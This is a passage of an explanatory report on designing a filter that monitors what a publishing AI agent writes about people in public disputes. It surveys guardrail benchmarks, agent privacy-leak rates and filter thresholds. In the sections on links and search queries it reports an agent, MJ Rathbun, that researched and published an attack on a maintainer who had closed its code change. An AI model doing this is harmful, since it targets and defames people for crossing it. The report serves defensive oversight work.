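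A guardrail model is a language model that checks what another program receives or writes. Some are trained to keep a chatbot on its assigned subject. For this training, Sreedhar and colleagues generated 1,080 conversations in nine fields, such as banking and travel, each with written instructions on what the chatbot may discuss. They then inserted messages meant to draw the chatbot off topic. GPT-4 Turbo declined 74% of the off-topic messages it had written itself, but only 53% of those that two human experts had written for 20 banking conversations. The human messages were closer in cosine similarity to the chatbot's previous turn, which may be why they were harder to recognize.

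Training helped a great deal. A 43-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's examples declined 99% of the artificial messages and 75% of the human ones. Another version, trained on a different model's examples, declined 95% of the human messages, but about one in five of its refusals was a mistake. Nearly all the models became easier to distract as conversations grew longer.

These models are trained to resist a user who changes the subject. When an agent writes about Quinn, the agent is the one changing the subject, so a topic-control model would have to read the agent's draft as if someone else had written it. The model would also need precise instructions. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) acknowledges that "off-topic" becomes hard to define when a chatbot's instructions are extremely open-ended. The written question in the controversy record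 would be precise enough, unlike an instruction such as "Write about local politics."

NVIDIA has since used the CantTalkAboutThis conversations to help train a small guard model that accepts and reasons about a written policy, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). This model suits the filter better because the policy can contain the question in dispute, Quinn's role and the relevance checks. The filter's developers can change the policy for each article without retraining the model.

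In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models follow policies of this kind. They used models to generate 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in ten areas, including privacy and defamation, and had other models and human experts check the results. Each conversation came with three policies: one with about 16 independent rules, one that added exceptions and conditions, and one that expressed similar rules in an invented vocabulary. A model had to name every broken rule and no others. The table shows how often two models did this.

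| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time would get all 16 right only about half the time, so the score of 54% is less alarming than it looks. The second column matters more here because "Leave out her health, unless she raised it herself" is a rule with an exception, and both models handled such rules much better one at a time. In that test, the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, which presumably accounts for some of the gain. A filter's designers can do the same,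 because they know in advance which exceptions go with which rule.

Models often matched a keyword without checking who had made the claim or whether the sentence denied it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had only attributed to somebody else as the chatbot's own. A filter with this fault might block "Quinn denied that a rival company had paid her" as an accusation, or pass an accusation because the word "denied" appears nearby. GPT-5.5 also refused to answer in 8% of cases when it read the whole policy. The filter should send any refusal to a human, since a refusal doesn't mean the text passed.

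Asking for reasons before the verdict usually helps. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained the same model with and without written reasoning and compared their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On policies unseen in training, reasoning raised the average from 0.845 to 0.878. Reasoning limited to one sentence scored 0.854, about a quarter of that gain. The researchers conclude that one sentence is enough for safety classification, which holds for their standard safety tests, where one sentence and about fifteen sentences both scored 0.841. But every controversy gives the filter an unfamiliar policy, so the longer reasoning is probably worth using.

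In Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues' *AdaGuard* (2026), reasoning raised the score of a guard model from the bank Capital One from 86.6 to 88.2 out of 100 on the developers' own artificial test, but it also raised the average time per example from 2.6 to 11.6 seconds. When the model chose which rules to reason about, it also scored 88.2, in 7.5 seconds. A customer waiting for a chatbot might notice the difference, but it matters little when an agent is publishing an article. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B fell from 86.7 at its shortest reasoning setting to 77.7 at its longest, which took about a minute per example.

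A different guard model with the same name, described in *AdaGuard* (2026), found the complete set of broken rules in 77% of its test examples, and did just as well with policies of 51 to 100 rules. So the number of rules may matter less than how they interact. All of these tests used chats, user requests or records of an agent's steps, not articles about named people.

A written reason also gives a human reviewer something to disagree with, but it might equally persuade the reviewer to accept a bad verdict. *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduced a guard model that explains its decisions, leaves to further research how such explanations affect people's trust.

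The filter can reasonably use embeddings to find candidate records and a language model to judge each statement, one relevance check at a time. It should never pass or cut a statement based on similarity alone.

### Harmless details that identify a home or a routine

Suppose Quinn's town has 4,000 homes, and an agent publishes three posts about the incinerator. One mentions that she lives on the truck route, which leaves 200 homes. Another mentions that her house is on a corner, as one house in ten is, which leaves 20. The last describes the greenhouse in her front yard. If one home in 20 has a greenhouse there, the number of homes left is

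4,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1

None of the posts contains an address, and each detail would pass a check for phone numbers and street names. The multiplication is exact only if the details are independent, which is rarely quite true, since corner houses, for example, may have more room for greenhouses. But the number of possible matches falls so quickly that a moderate error hardly matters.

A routine can emerge in the same way. One post mentions that Quinn goes running before school, and another that she passes the incinerator site every morning. Her school's website gives the time of the first lesson. From these details, a stranger can work out roughly where and when to find her alone. Chen and colleagues' profiling system inferred a volunteer's commute in much the same way.

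The filter can allow one general fact about where a person lives, such as "near the truck route", and refer any further clue about the home to a human. This limit is crude, but it is better than estimating how many homes still fit after each new detail. An accurate count would require the filter to search for Quinn's house, which would produce the information it is trying to keep private. Details about when someone is regularly in a particular place should stay blocked, as the relevance checks already require. These rules will sometimes remove a pleasant, harmless detail. They also can't account for everything readers know from elsewhere, since Quinn's neighbors, for example, already know where Quinn lives.

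### Insinuation and links

An article can also imply an accusation without stating it, as in these two true sentences: "Quinn's campaign began collecting donations in May. In June she bought a new car." A reader will suspect that she spent the donations on the car, though neither sentence includes that claim. Splitting the text between the two sentences removes the suggestion.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives a condition that helps catch this. A claim taken out of a text should be understandable alone and mean the same thing alone as it does beside the other claims. The sentence about the car fails the second part. When that happens, the filter can have a language model write out the suggested claim, "Quinn spent campaign donations on a car", and run it through the procedure separately. This claim has no source, but donors would need to know if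 it were true, so the filter refers it.

A model asked to find hidden suggestions will find too many, because ordinary writing depends on readers connecting one sentence with the next. "Quinn handed in the petition on Monday, and the council postponed its vote on Tuesday" suggests that the petition caused the delay. That suggestion may be wrong, but it doesn't harm Quinn. The filter should check only for suggestions that would damage someone or expose something private.

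Removing a detail can also create an insinuation. Suppose the original draft had a sentence between the two sentences about Quinn inheriting money from an aunt. If the filter removes it as an unrelated family matter, the remaining text makes her look like a thief. The procedure therefore checks the edited draft, not the original. In this case, the filter should also remove the mention of the car.

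A filter that reads only the draft can miss drift on linked pages. The MJ Rathbun agent's comment under the closed contribution was harmless in itself, but it linked to the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The filter therefore has to open each linked page and check what it contains about the people in the draft.

Linked pages should not all have to pass the same test as the agent's own text. The council's minutes, for example, may record the home address of everyone who spoke, but they are still the best source for what Quinn told the meeting. A practical rule is to allow a link when the page is mainly about the dispute and supports a particular statement in the draft. The filter should refer links to pages that are mainly about the person, such as a property listing or a divorce file, and links that take readers directly to a personal detail within a longer page. Where possible, quoting the minutes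 and naming the meeting without linking may be better still. Pages can also change after publication, so the filter should record when it checked them.

### A running record for each person

An agent that publishes every day can drift slowly into personal details. Its first post about the incinerator might make ten statements about Quinn, none of them personal. By the fifth post, three could be personal, each having barely passed the filter. A filter that checks each draft without considering earlier posts will not detect the trend, and it will miss the combination of the corner house and the greenhouse if they appear in separate posts.

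The filter therefore needs a running record of what the agent has already published about each person. The record should also cover the operator's other agents, since otherwise one could publish the street and another a description of the house. It should count blocked attempts too. If an agent has tried five times to mention Quinn's marriage, a sixth sentence about "changes at home" deserves a closer look than it would from an agent that had never raised the subject.

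The running record can reveal when there are too many posts about one person, which relevance checks don't cover. Forty accurate, relevant posts about Quinn in one month would each pass, but together they would dominate the search results for her name, and she might reasonably feel hounded. A human should decide whether something such as daily reporting on a council hearing justifies so many posts.

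This record would gather in one place details about Quinn that had been scattered across many posts, so it risks becoming the kind of profile the filter is supposed to prevent. The designers can reduce the risk by storing links to the published posts and a category for each detail, such as "home" or "routine", instead of copying the details. For a blocked statement, the filter should store only the category and the date. It should delete the entry when Quinn's public status has ended and the posts are no longer online. While the posts are online, deleting the record would protect her very little and would let the agent add another clue to those already published.

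### What search queries show before there is a draft

The MJ Rathbun agent looked up Shambaugh's profile before it had written an attack that a filter could check. In Quinn's case, a filter that can see an agent's searches could detect the same shift from the topic to the person when the queries change from "incinerator traffic forecast" to "Mara Quinn divorce" and "Mara Quinn brother arrested".

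Checking facts normally requires background research, and good reporters look up far more than they publish. To find out whether a rival waste company is paying Quinn, an agent may have to search company filings, her past employers and perhaps her relatives' businesses. To be sure that a conviction belongs to a different Mara Quinn, it has to read about the conviction. If the filter blocked these searches, the agent might publish more false statements. It is also hard to tell from a query how the agent will use the answer. "Mara Quinn brother" could come from an agent looking for gossip or from one checking for a conflict of interest.

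The filter should seldom block a search, but it can use the agent's queries to interpret the draft. Suppose the draft contains the sentence "Quinn has had a difficult few years." This looks harmless, but if the agent has just run ten queries about her divorce and her health, the sentence probably alludes to them, and the filter can cut it or ask the agent for the source. The order of events can also indicate why the agent ran a search. An agent that searches for a person's employers after finding a claim about payments is probably checking the claim. In the matplotlib case, the agent searched for Shambaugh's record after he had closed its code change, and it had no claim about him to check.

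A few searches are worth stopping immediately, such as those for where Quinn's son goes to school or when she leaves home. The answers are irrelevant to the permit, and once the agent has them, they may end up in its log or reach another agent even if they never appear in a draft.

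## How accurate such a filter can be, and where to set its threshold

Nobody appears to have measured how accurately a filter can judge whether a detail about Mara Quinn belongs in an article about the incinerator. Studies of related skills, such as rating how private a text is and keeping a secret from the wrong recipient, give a rough idea of how often the filter would be wrong. The designer then has to decide which kind of mistake to risk more when setting the threshold.

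### How far people agree about privacy

Measuring accuracy requires a standard, and people disagree about what is private. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people from 45 countries to rate 20 texts each, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts in the study came from ten collections, including emails, product reviews and posts from mental health forums. Thirteen language models rated all 250 on the same scale.

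The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Agreement among the participants was only 0.39. Averaging over pairs of people gave 0.54, but two people would typically have had only one or two texts in common, so the lower figure is safer to use. Some participants called any text harmless if they couldn't identify the writer, while others judged by how sensitive the topic was.

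The commercial models' ratings agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.84. Models' ratings generally matched the average human rating well, but they matched any one person's ratings only about as well as another person's would. A model's ratings can therefore track average opinion well and still differ from Quinn's judgment about her own life.

Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that models tend to overrate sensitivity, since the models' average rating was 2.6 and people's was 2.4. Small models account for much of this difference. One averaged 3.6, whereas GPT-4.1 averaged 2.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.1, both below the human average. But on posts from one mental health forum, nearly every model gave higher ratings than people did. A filter that relied on such ratings might too often block health details that a campaigner had raised herself.

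The raters judged each text by its content alone, without knowing who would read it or why, although the filter's decision has to depend mostly on those two facts.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, treats privacy as the proper flow of information, not as secrecy. Each setting, such as a clinic or a workplace, has its own norms about who may tell what to whom, and a flow that breaks those norms violates privacy. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists the five parameters that describe a flow. The table applies them to Quinn's depression.

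| Parameter | Quinn tells her doctor | An agent publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Quinn | Quinn |
| Sender | Quinn | The agent |
| Receiver | Her doctor | Anyone on the web |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it passes) | In confidence, for her treatment | Without her consent |

This explains why a fact can be proper in one place and improper in another, but someone still has to specify the norms. The law of limited-purpose public figures suggests a norm for public debate, which is that details about a participant may reach the public if they are germane to that person's part in the dispute. The five parameters don't include the controversy, so a designer would have to write it into the transmission principle, for example as "only as far as it bears on the permit".

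Mireshghallah and colleagues used the theory to build ConfAIde, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the model estimates how sensitive people consider a type of information, such as health. At the hardest, several people discuss a secret about a colleague before the colleague joins the meeting, and the model has to write a summary for everyone. GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at 0.8 on the easiest level but only 0.1 on the third. On the hardest, GPT-4 revealed private information to the wrong people 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, even with instructions to protect privacy. Both models are now old, but the gap between rating a topic and handling a specific case is still a good reason to test a filter's whole decision.

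An earlier project, *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022), tried to learn the norms from official practice. It collected about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text, including decisions of the U.S. Board of Immigration Appeals, which prints some applicants' full names and replaces others with initials. The researchers hid the words that referred to the applicant and trained a small model to predict from a paragraph whether the board had used initials, reaching an F1 score of about 80%. They then added sentences to unrelated biographies. Mentioning asylum or torture made the model more likely to predict initials, and mentioning a crime made it less likely, which fits the federal rules on disclosure.

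This shows that a program can learn a contextual privacy rule that nobody has written out for it. But many of the words most strongly associated with initials were ordinary legal language, so irrelevant patterns probably affected the result. Initials also hide a person's identity altogether, so learning when to use them doesn't teach a filter what to leave out about someone it must name.

### What current agents disclose

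Newer benchmarks give an agent a task and check what it reveals while doing it. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of models and agent software on 936 office tasks, such as sending a manager an update on job applicants. Each task had a contract, which the agents did not see, listing the details they could share and those they had to keep from certain people.

Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code leaked something in 32.5% of tasks, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%, the highest. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0%, depending on the software around it. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers worded the tasks to tempt agents into oversharing and kept only those on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between types of information are more useful here. On average, agents leaked 17% of credit card details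 but 85% of personal preferences. They protect details that look sensitive anywhere much better than details that are improper to share only in some contexts, and a filter for public figures deals mostly with the second kind.

Guo and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 read each agent's actions and decide what had leaked. It agreed with human judgments on 95.5% of 157 protected details. This is encouraging for a filter that works from a written record, but the contract specified which details were off limits, so GPT-5.4 only had to find them in the text. A filter would also have to work out that Quinn's depression is off limits but her asthma is not.

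Blocking too much is also an error, but few benchmarks count it. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked 599 people to mark whether agents' responses leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed. Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78% of the time and about omissions 76% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was moderate for leaks (0.56, where 1 is perfect) but slight for omissions (0.12), partly because people marked so few omissions. The table shows how three models did on 200 test cases, according to two model judges that were given the human annotations.

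| Model and instructions | Leaked | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra privacy instructions | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra privacy instructions | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 41.4% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, extra privacy instructions | 30.3% | 32.6% | 47.9% |

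Here too, the researchers selected cases that had caused leaks. With the extra instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked less but left out more information that readers needed. A filter's threshold controls this same tradeoff. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for a planning method that considers what each recipient could infer. The method cut privacy failures at individual steps by 53–80% but made the agents less useful, to a degree that varied by model.

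CIMemories comes closest to testing a person together with a topic. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it gives a model about 100 facts about an invented person and a series of tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. It labels each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, so a person's income belongs in the loan application but their medical history does not. *It Takes Two* (2026) used it to test a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and found that after 48 tasks the model had improperly revealed about 26% of the facts at least once. Further training kept this share below 5%.

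### What these tests leave out

The people in these tests are mostly private individuals, and the recipient is usually a specific person, such as a manager or a hotel clerk. The tests never require the model to distinguish someone who leads a campaign from someone who only signed a petition. Most of the cases are artificial, because using real private messages would invade someone's privacy.

Data from related fields covers parts of the problem. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a method for finding defamatory posts in German that checks whether a statement contributes to discussion of a topic of public interest, but not what role the person has in that topic. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026), a study of privacy incidents, uses a person-level label for whether the person affected is widely recognized. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025)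 includes exam-style questions on the disclosure of private facts, but doesn't organize them by controversy. There may be no public benchmark that labels statements by person and controversy together, although one could exist outside the research on privacy and language models.

Prompt wording also makes a filter's accuracy uncertain. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, complain that researchers overlook how much a model's answers can depend on a prompt's phrasing and the order of its options. Developers should therefore repeat any test of a filter with reworded instructions.

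### A test for the person and the topic together

A better test would use pairs of cases in which the statement stays the same but the right answer changes. Suppose Quinn also becomes a leading participant in a separate dispute over how the town's schools should grade essays.

| Statement | Germane | Not germane |
|---|---|---|
| A parent complained about how Quinn graded an essay | Quinn, grading dispute | Quinn, permit dispute |
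| Quinn lives near the truck route | Quinn, permit dispute | Quinn, grading dispute |
| She has not read the emissions report | Quinn, permit dispute | A neighbor who only signed the petition, permit dispute |
| He had dinner with the company's owner | The mayor, permit dispute | A neighbor who only signed the petition, permit dispute |

The top two pairs put one person in two controversies, and the others put two people in one controversy. The test should also include simple programs for comparison. One would receive the statement and the person but not the controversy. When the person is Quinn both times, its two inputs are identical, so it gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right. Another program would receive the statement and the controversy but not the person, and would fail on the other pairs in the same way. A filter should get credit for a pair only if it answers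 both halves correctly.

A filter can have a high average score even if it fails on every such pair. In a test of 1,000 statements, 900 might be easy because they contain home addresses or concern heads of state and people with no public role. The other 100 form 50 pairs, each placing one person in two different controversies. A filter that ignores the controversy could classify all the easy statements and one statement in each pair correctly, scoring 95% without getting both statements right in any pair. OpenAI's Privacy Filter scores highly at finding names, but those scores don't measure whether it can take the controversy into account.

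The test would also need a few hundred pairs. If a filter gets 40 out of 50 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. With 320 out of 400, the range narrows to 76–84%. Using invented people prevents a model from answering from memory, but the test should include some real disputes too, since invented ones tend to be tidier.

### Labels from court opinions

Court opinions are an obvious source of test answers, because a judge has already examined the person, the dispute and the statement. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that PrivaCI-Bench, another benchmark, takes cases from court decisions. The opinion in *Waldbaum*, for example, would supply a germane statement about a supermarket executive's losses. A test writer could then pair that case with one that has the same statement but a different controversy.

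Labels taken from court opinions would be biased. People sue over serious accusations, seldom over a remark about an essay grade, and easy cases rarely produce long opinions. Many opinions never address germaneness because the court finds no controversy or no prominent role for the plaintiff. Courts also decide what the law should punish, so a ruling for the publisher doesn't show that a careful agent should have published. A program that labeled each case only by who won would also miss procedural differences like those between the Sipple and Diaz rulings.

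Norms for naming parties also vary by place. Henderson and colleagues note that American courts name the parties in ordinary civil cases, while German courts leave out all identifying information. Old judicial opinions can also reflect attitudes that few people would now defend. A judge writes up the facts after deciding the case, so the wording may reveal the outcome.

Court opinions are probably most useful as a source of facts. Several people could then label each statement by the filter's own standard, without seeing how the court ruled. The test should keep their disagreements, because the filter should refer a statement to a human when careful readers disagree about it.

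### How errors compound

The filter reaches a decision in several steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Suppose it identifies the right person 98% of the time, chooses the right controversy record 90% of the time, judges the person's role correctly 90% of the time and judges relevance correctly 85% of the time. These figures are invented, but not especially pessimistic. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four steps are right is

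0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.67

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A confusing paragraph may cause the filter to both choose the wrong record and misjudge the role. All four steps are right 85% of the time if the errors overlap as much as possible, and 63% of the time if they never overlap. The filter's decisions will be somewhat more accurate than its reasoning, because it can also get the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by blocking a mention of Quinn's depression after matching it to the wrong dispute.

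If every wrong step counts as a wrong decision, the filter errs on about 33% of statements, and an article with ten such statements would have only about a 2% chance of being filtered without a mistake. On the ten earlier statements about Quinn, that error rate is better than a single label's 40% but worse than the 20% for separate rules on health, family and work. A topic check is therefore worth its extra effort only if the steps before the relevance check are reliable too.

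Improving the weakest step, judging relevance, increases the filter's overall accuracy the most. Raising that step's accuracy from 85% to 95% would bring the total to 75%, while identifying people perfectly would bring it only to 69%. Identification still needs care, because attributing a stranger's conviction to Quinn is worse than most errors in judging relevance.

When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. If a filter's answers vary from run to run, an agent that keeps resubmitting a blocked sentence may eventually get it through. The filter should therefore save its decision and apply it to later versions of the same claim.

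### Where to set the threshold

Since the filter can't be certain, it needs a rule for acting on a probability. Let p be the probability that a true personal detail is germane. Let H be the harm from publishing it if it is not germane, and B the cost of blocking it if it is. Publishing has an expected cost of (1 − p)H, and blocking has an expected cost of pB. The filter should publish when

(1 − p)H < pB

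which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

If exposing an irrelevant detail is nine times as bad as losing a relevant one, then H is 9, B is 1 and the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so 90 and 10 would give the same answer. The ratio is a value judgment, and no benchmark can supply it. It should also vary with the detail, as in these examples:

| Detail | H | B | Publish if p is above |
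|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn once worked as a statistician | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Quinn has separated from her husband | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Quinn once received treatment for depression | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| The mayor owns shares in a construction firm | 3 | 6 | 0.33 |

The formula covers only relevance. Catching a false accusation about the mayor's shares requires a separate check for truth, however low the threshold is. The filter also applies its fixed rules, such as the one against home addresses, regardless of the probability.

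With the accuracies above, the filter gets the person, record and role all right only about 79% of the time. If it treated every case alike, a well-calibrated p could not be much above 0.79, even for a detail that is certain to be relevant when all three are right. A threshold of 0.9 would then block every such detail. To pass any, the filter has to distinguish easy cases from hard ones. "Mara Quinn, who leads the campaign" leaves little doubt about the person or the role, while "a local teacher" leaves a lot.

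The probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the details the filter assigns 0.9 are germane. Developers can check this only against human labels, and people disagree. If every case in PrivacyAlign had split people in the same proportion, 78% agreement would mean a split of about 88 to 12. A detail with that much support would fall just below the threshold.

### Whether blocking protects people from fair criticism

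Suppose ten details about Quinn each have a 0.8 probability of being germane. The filter blocks all ten, which on average withholds eight germane details to keep out two that are not. By the formula this is correct, because the eight losses count as 8 units of harm and the two exposures would have counted as 18. But readers may reasonably object that they have lost most of what they were entitled to know.

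According to *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights has expressed a similar concern about the law, warning that free political debate could not survive if politicians could suppress reports of their opinions on public matters by calling those opinions private data. Developers have a motive to suppress too much. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) observes that a company worried about defamation could tune its model to produce only positive content. The company would face the lawsuit if its agent exposed or defamed somebody, while missing criticism would harm readers, so a company left to itself will probably set B too low.

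The relevance checks partly answer this objection. The filter allows anything Quinn publicly said or did in the dispute without applying a threshold, so the agent can always report that her leaflet gave the wrong figure for emissions. The threshold applies only to personal details, and withholding those suppresses less criticism.

B should be higher for people with power. According to *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025), the European court is more likely to favor expression over privacy when a publication concerns a politician than when it concerns an ordinary citizen. The mayor can influence the permit, so a missing fact about his finances could do the town a good deal of harm.

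Developers should also compare how often the filter blocks germane praise of a person with how often it blocks germane criticism. If "Quinn worked as a statistician" passes and "Quinn failed her statistics course" is blocked, the filter is shielding her from criticism, even if its overall error rate is low.

### Review and appeal

Instead of publishing or blocking a detail, the filter can refer it to a human reviewer. If a review costs C and the reviewer is always right, the filter should refer a detail whenever C is less than both (1 − p)H and pB. With H at 9, B at 1 and C at 0.3, it would block details when p is below 0.3, publish them when p is above about 0.97, and refer everything in between. If C rose above 0.9, the filter would never refer a detail and would go back to the single threshold.

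That range will probably include many of the personal details in a draft, and reviewers are sometimes wrong. Judging by the agreement in PrivacyAlign, a second reviewer might contradict the first about one time in five. For details that could do serious harm, it makes sense to ask two reviewers and publish only if both agree.

Quinn needs a way to appeal after publication. She should be able to see the controversy record and the reason for the filter's decision, and to have a person reconsider both. An appeal can correct the page and prevent a repeat, but it can't make readers forget her medical history, which is one reason to set H high from the start. The agent's operator should also be able to appeal a blocked sentence by providing new sources, but not by adding background to the draft.

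Readers can't appeal, because they don't know what the filter removed. Most complaints will therefore come from people whose details the agent published, and a developer who adjusted the threshold in response would keep making it stricter. Regularly checking a random sample of decisions, including blocked statements, would show whether the filter was also removing criticism that readers should have seen.
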